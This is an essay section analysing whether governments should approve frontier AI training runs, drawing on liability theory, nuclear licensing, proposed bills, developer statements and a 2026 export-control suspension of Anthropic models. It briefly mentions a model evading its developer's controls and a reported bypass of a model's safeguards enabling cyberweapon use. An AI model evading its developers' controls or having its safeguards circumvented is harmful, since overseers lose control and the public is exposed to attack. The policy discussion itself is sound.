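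Liability could be an alternative to approval, because a company that has to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. The economist Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that liability is better if companies know more about their risks than regulators do, and that regulation is better if companies couldn't pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit.

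A catastrophe could easily exceed what a developer can pay. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* (Ghaffary and Eastland) puts Anthropic's value after its latest funding round at $965 billion. If a training run had a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in damage, the expected harm would be $50 billion. The company couldn't lose more than it was worth, so its expected loss would be at most $9.65 billion, or about a fifth of the total. But developers also don't capture the full benefit of their work, and an authority that looks only at harm would refuse some runs that are good for society.

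Shavell's point about knowledge counts against requiring approval, because the developer understands its run better than an official does. Suppose an authority reviews 100 planned runs, of which 5 are dangerous, and refuses 80% of the dangerous runs and 20% of the safe ones. It would refuse 4 dangerous runs and 19 safe ones, so only 17% of its refusals would be correct. These mistakes would do much less harm if the authority could attach conditions, such as a stronger sandbox or an extra test at a checkpoint, instead of only approving or refusing runs.

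The authority may also come to serve the companies it regulates. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, partly to keep competitors out. A $10 million application adds 0.5% to the cost of a $2 billion training run but 10% to the cost of a $100 million run. Setting the threshold high enough to exempt smaller developers would reduce the largest companies' advantage, but it wouldn't stop those companies from hiring the agency's best reviewers.

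Refusing to approve a training run might not reduce the danger if a less careful competitor did the work instead. Suppose the run has a 5% chance of causing a disaster and a rival's version would have an 8% chance. If the rival would go ahead only after a refusal, refusing lowers the total risk only if the rival is less than 62.5% likely to do so (5 ÷ 8).

To deal with training runs moving abroad, Belfield proposes an agreement under which states could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI. He argues that this is feasible because many steps in the chip supply chain can each be performed by only one to three companies in the world. He concedes that the plan would lose much of its appeal if developers learned to train frontier models with far less compute or across many scattered sites.

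A government could also abuse the power to refuse training runs to favour friendly companies, punish those that criticise it, or keep the strongest models for its own security services. Judicial review and published standards would limit such abuse, but an emergency order can do a lot of damage before a court hears the case.

The argument for government approval is strongest for the few training runs that are very large or give highly capable models new tools, at companies whose mistakes could cause more damage than they could pay for. It is weak for ordinary research, where an official would be unlikely to judge better than the developer.

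### Approval in stages

A legislature could introduce the system in stages. Belfield's proposal, written in September 2024 and published online in July 2025, would first have companies notify the government of planned frontier runs. Later they would also submit a risk assessment, possibly a safety case, covering the expected capabilities, security measures and testing plans. Outside assessors could comment on it. Eventually a regulator might have to approve particular runs, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

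Data centres would also report large computing jobs, and auditors might send coded challenges to randomly selected chips. A chip that didn't answer in time might be working on an unreported run, and auditors wouldn't need to see its data to find this out. The government would enforce the system partly by barring companies that refused to take part from acquiring large numbers of advanced chips.

Belfield is probably right that the paperwork would add little to the planning developers already do, but waiting for an answer could be a much greater burden than writing the application. He also doesn't specify what should trigger each new stage beyond growing capabilities and risks. A law could use a definite event as the trigger, such as a developer finding that it can't rule out a Critical capability, as OpenAI did with Astra in August 2026.

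The traditional procedure for licensing nuclear reactors in the United States has two steps. A company needs a construction permit before building a reactor and an operating licence before running it. To get the permit, the company submits a preliminary safety analysis covering the site and the main features of the design. The regulator's staff review the analysis, an independent committee of experts gives its opinion, and the regulator holds a hearing even if nobody objects.

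The company can get the permit with an incomplete design and some safety questions open, as long as it identifies those questions and has a research programme that can reasonably be expected to answer them before construction ends. A similar permit for a training run could allow pre-training and list what the developer must establish before giving the model tools.

An early permit doesn't remove the problem of sunk costs, as a dispute over the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit showed. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission allowed construction to begin, although its own safety committee thought there was too little evidence that the reactor could operate safely at that site. Labour unions challenged the permit. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1961 because the commission would still have to decide on the operating licence. Justice William Douglas dissented, arguing that once a company had invested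 millions, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant". The reactor received its licence, and in 1966 part of its fuel melted, without serious harm to the public.

Reviewers of a training run would face the same pressure at the second decision, so the first decision should settle any question that would be very expensive to reopen later. They would also have to work much faster than nuclear regulators. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved construction of Hermes, a small test reactor, in December 2023 after a review of about two years. An AI developer can produce several generations of models in that time. A deadline of 30 or 60 days, with the review taking place while the company prepares the run, would be more realistic, but only if the authority already had qualified staff.

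#### A bill that starts with a pause

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced a bill in September 2026 that would ban artificial superintelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reported that companies would need government authorisation to develop advanced models and government approval to deploy them.

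The bill would cover models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold the new department could adjust every year. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered model until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules, as The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* explains. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations by Belfield's figures, so the bill would cover models far behind today's best. The ban on modification might also stop a company from fixing a safety flaw in a model already in use. Since the pause would depend on staffing, a president who opposed the department could prolong it by leaving posts empty, or end it early by filling them with people who would write weak rules.

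Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that the bill gained support after the Democrats won both chambers in November, but that more moderate Democrats may not back it. Both versions were still in committee. Even if the bill fails, it would put training permits on the agenda of a Congress that has so far concentrated on the release of models.

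### What developers have asked for

In February 2023, OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* that at some point "it may be important to get independent review before starting to train future systems". The sentence does not specify who would carry out the review or whether the reviewer could refuse approval.

Other developers took related positions that year. For *Lab Statements on AI Governance*, Wei, Moulange and colleagues spent nine hours searching three companies' public statements. They counted all three as supporting independent review before training, but their notes describe weaker positions for two. Google DeepMind supported internal reviews, which involve no outsiders. Anthropic supported registering large models before training, which gives an authority no power to refuse permission.

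By 2026 the companies were speaking more openly about the danger, but most of their proposals concerned deployment. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that in a June essay Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for giving officials a way to stop or discourage the release of any model that outside assessors judged too risky. In his September essay, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, he wrote that the industry must improve frontier capabilities more slowly. He also thought that the perceived need to stay ahead of China limited how far democracies could slow down, and that the higher forms of global agreement were unlikely. Elon Musk agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right but the details needed work.

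Employees have also asked for changes, and the Pacing the Frontier petition at OpenAI is evidence that concern about the pace extends well beyond a few executives. But neither group holds public office, so an agreement between them about the right speed would still be a decision by the industry.

Anthropic turned some of its ideas into a draft bill in October. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* quotes a company spokesperson as saying that the bill would let the federal government block or deter dangerous deployments, and require testing, independent evaluation and strong security. Mehr News, an Iranian agency relaying reports by Reuters and Politico, says that under the bill's conditions the danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and come from biological weapons, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. It would also have to threaten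 more than $1 billion in damage, or death or injury to more than 50 people.

Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge to halt a model's development, deployment or internal use. No official could order a halt alone. This would protect companies against arbitrary orders, but the draft would be of little use before a training run starts, because a judge would need persuasive evidence of imminent danger and a training plan rarely provides it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend development directly.

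OpenAI made the broadest statement about democratic consent. Business Today quotes its post on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors with less and less human help. OpenAI wrote that whether and how to proceed must depend on preserving human control and on "informed democratic choices" about the benefits and risks. It said fully autonomous self-improvement was not yet happening and that nobody should pursue it until it was safe.

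This principle is stronger than OpenAI's 2023 remark because it refers to democratic choices about whether to proceed at all. But the quoted passage doesn't specify who would make the choice, or what the company would do if voters or legislators said no. If OpenAI decides for itself when the public has made an informed choice, it keeps the right to decide. OpenAI could make the promise testable by identifying one kind of training run that it won't start without a public authority's consent.

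### An administration opposed to slowing AI

The companies were addressing a government that didn't want to slow AI down. President Trump dismissed calls to do so as "negative forces", Yeni Şafak reports. In Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, he rejected what he called overly burdensome regulation and ruled out mandatory licensing before release, but included national security measures. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

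That executive order, number 14434, put no duties on companies, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). It mainly directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The law firm notes that the voluntary accord signed the same day could still influence what courts and regulators consider reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign.

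The administration did ask for some controls. In October its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, from CNA, reports that the two sides agreed on dates at a meeting on 3 December. The companies will form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. Neither step gives officials the right to refuse a training run.

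A government that chooses faster AI development can still be exercising civilian control. Trump won an election, and on Feaver's view he has the right to be wrong about its pace. The administration's critics can try to persuade voters or Congress, but they can't fairly claim that elected leaders have no say just because those leaders decline to slow the companies down.

However, an official's general support for fast progress doesn't amount to approval of each run. Without advance notice, the administration can't know that a particular run uses an architecture that is hard to monitor, or that the developer has doubts about its own sandbox. Truman, by contrast, knew which weapon he was deciding about. A notice requirement would be compatible with a policy of speed, and it would let officials deliberately choose to let a run proceed.

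### The order of 12 June 2026

The same administration that rejected licensing issued an order that led to two of the world's most capable models being taken offline for nearly three weeks. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone.

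The facts behind the order are disputed, and Rozenshtein gives both accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon usable, and that Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw. It also says that, in the demonstration the company reviewed, the method exposed a few minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and outsiders couldn't check the government's evidence.

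#### The legal basis

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security notes that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described using them to control who may chat with a model as an unprecedented use of export-control law.

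The letter became public on 16 June, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the letter cites. One covers exports for military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the order applied to people from every foreign country, and the letter didn't explain what military-intelligence use the models served. The other lets agencies set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. It fits the government's concern better, but it still requires an export.

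The main legal question is whether a conversation with a model is an export. American rules treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. If Anthropic gave a foreign employee the model's weights, this would probably count as an export. An ordinary user receives only an answer, not the weights or the source code. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and in 2016 it explained that potential access to a technology isn't a release.

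The government could reply that foreign companies can extract a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing, because the rules exclude compiled software from the definition even though a skilled programmer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein suggests that some dangerous answers might count as controlled technology, but the letter restricted whole models, not particular answers. He also points out that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many lawmakers thought existing law didn't cover it.

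The Commerce Department had the power to issue such letters, but its authority to use one for this purpose was doubtful. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. The department eased some of the restrictions on Mythos three days later and lifted the whole order on 30 June, probably before any judge could rule on it.

#### Executive command or civilian control

The order passes part of the test. The Secretary of Commerce, Howard Lutnick, is a civilian official who answers to an elected president, and he stopped two models within hours. No law in force at the time had produced such a fast response. If Sacks's account is accurate, the government had also asked the company to act before compelling it.

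It fails the parts that concern rules and review. The letter was secret and didn't explain the security concern in detail. No published standard specified how resistant a model's safeguards had to be. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking ability. The administration was in a separate legal fight with Anthropic over its exclusion from Pentagon contracts. These facts don't prove that the order was political retaliation, but a fair procedure would have made that suspicion much easier to dismiss.

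Private talks ended the dispute. Ghaffary and Eastland report that Lutnick's 30 June letter credited Anthropic with promising to deter security risks and to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) quotes a social media post from the same day in which Lutnick said his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. The public didn't learn what standard the model had met.

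At the White House's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 that month to partners the government had approved, but objected that this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default". In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the administration's unpublished framework for AI models as a de facto licensing system and noted that outsiders didn't know which models it covered. The executive branch had thus moved towards approving releases, although its own order ruled out mandatory licensing.

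On balance, the June order was an exercise of executive command that only weakly qualified as civilian control. It came after training had ended, so it established no authority over the training run. Anthropic said it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Congress could write the same requirements into an approval system for training runs, with an emergency power that expires unless a judge renews it.

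### How the public could take part in time

A training run can last about 100 days, and OpenAI's pauses in 2026 lasted two weeks or less. Most forms of public participation take longer than a run or a pause, so the public can influence a run only if participation begins before the company commits to the run, or if someone has the power to make the company wait.

| Form of participation | Time needed | What it can change |
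|---|---|---|
| Legislative hearing | Weeks to arrange; much longer to produce a law | Can force disclosure; can't stop a run by itself |
| Citizens' assembly | Several months to over a year | General limits on later runs, if a legislature adopts them |
| Published plan with a comment period | Perhaps 30 to 60 days | The run itself, if an authority can impose conditions |
| Local vote on a data centre | Until the next election | Whether and where a company builds |

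Legislators can question executives under oath and demand documents, which may deter a company from taking a risk it would be embarrassed to defend. But they can't do much at short notice. When OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training three weeks earlier, Congress was out of session ahead of the midterm elections. Even a hearing the next day could have changed only later decisions.

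A citizens' assembly brings together randomly chosen people who hear from experts, discuss a question over several meetings and make recommendations. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens began discussing abortion in November 2016 and recommended changing the law in April 2017. Voters approved the change in a referendum in May 2018, 18 months after the discussions began. This process is far too slow for judging a single training run, but it could work well for a general question, such as how large a risk of losing control the public will accept and in exchange for what. Answering that question doesn't require years of technical training, as designing a sandbox does.

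Publishing a plan is the most practical way to let people comment on a particular training run. A company could disclose the run's purpose, safety conditions and expected level of capability without revealing the architecture. Someone must then be required to answer objections and have the power to change the plan. The unions could challenge the Fermi 1 permit because the law gave them a hearing before the licensing authority, but critics of a voluntarily published plan would have no such right.

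Voters already have some influence on the earliest commitment, the computing site. According to tracking data cited by Tom's Hardware and relayed in Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, communities voted on about 45 local ballot measures on data centres in the November elections and passed about 33 restrictive ones. Those voters worried mainly about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure, so the results are weak evidence of their views on frontier training. A company that loses in one town can also often build in another.

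In 1976, residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had a say in a technical decision before it took effect. Harvard was planning a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms. The city council asked for a halt to the riskier experiments and appointed a board of local residents to study them. The board heard from scientists on both sides for several months, then recommended allowing the research with stricter safeguards than the federal rules required. The city adopted its recommendations in February 1977, about seven months after the halt began.

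Cambridge could do this because the laboratory was inside the city and the researchers accepted the halt. Seven months would be a very long time to hold up a frontier run, at $20 million a day. A similar process for AI would have to consider a class of runs in advance, so that an authority could apply the residents' conclusions to each new plan within weeks.
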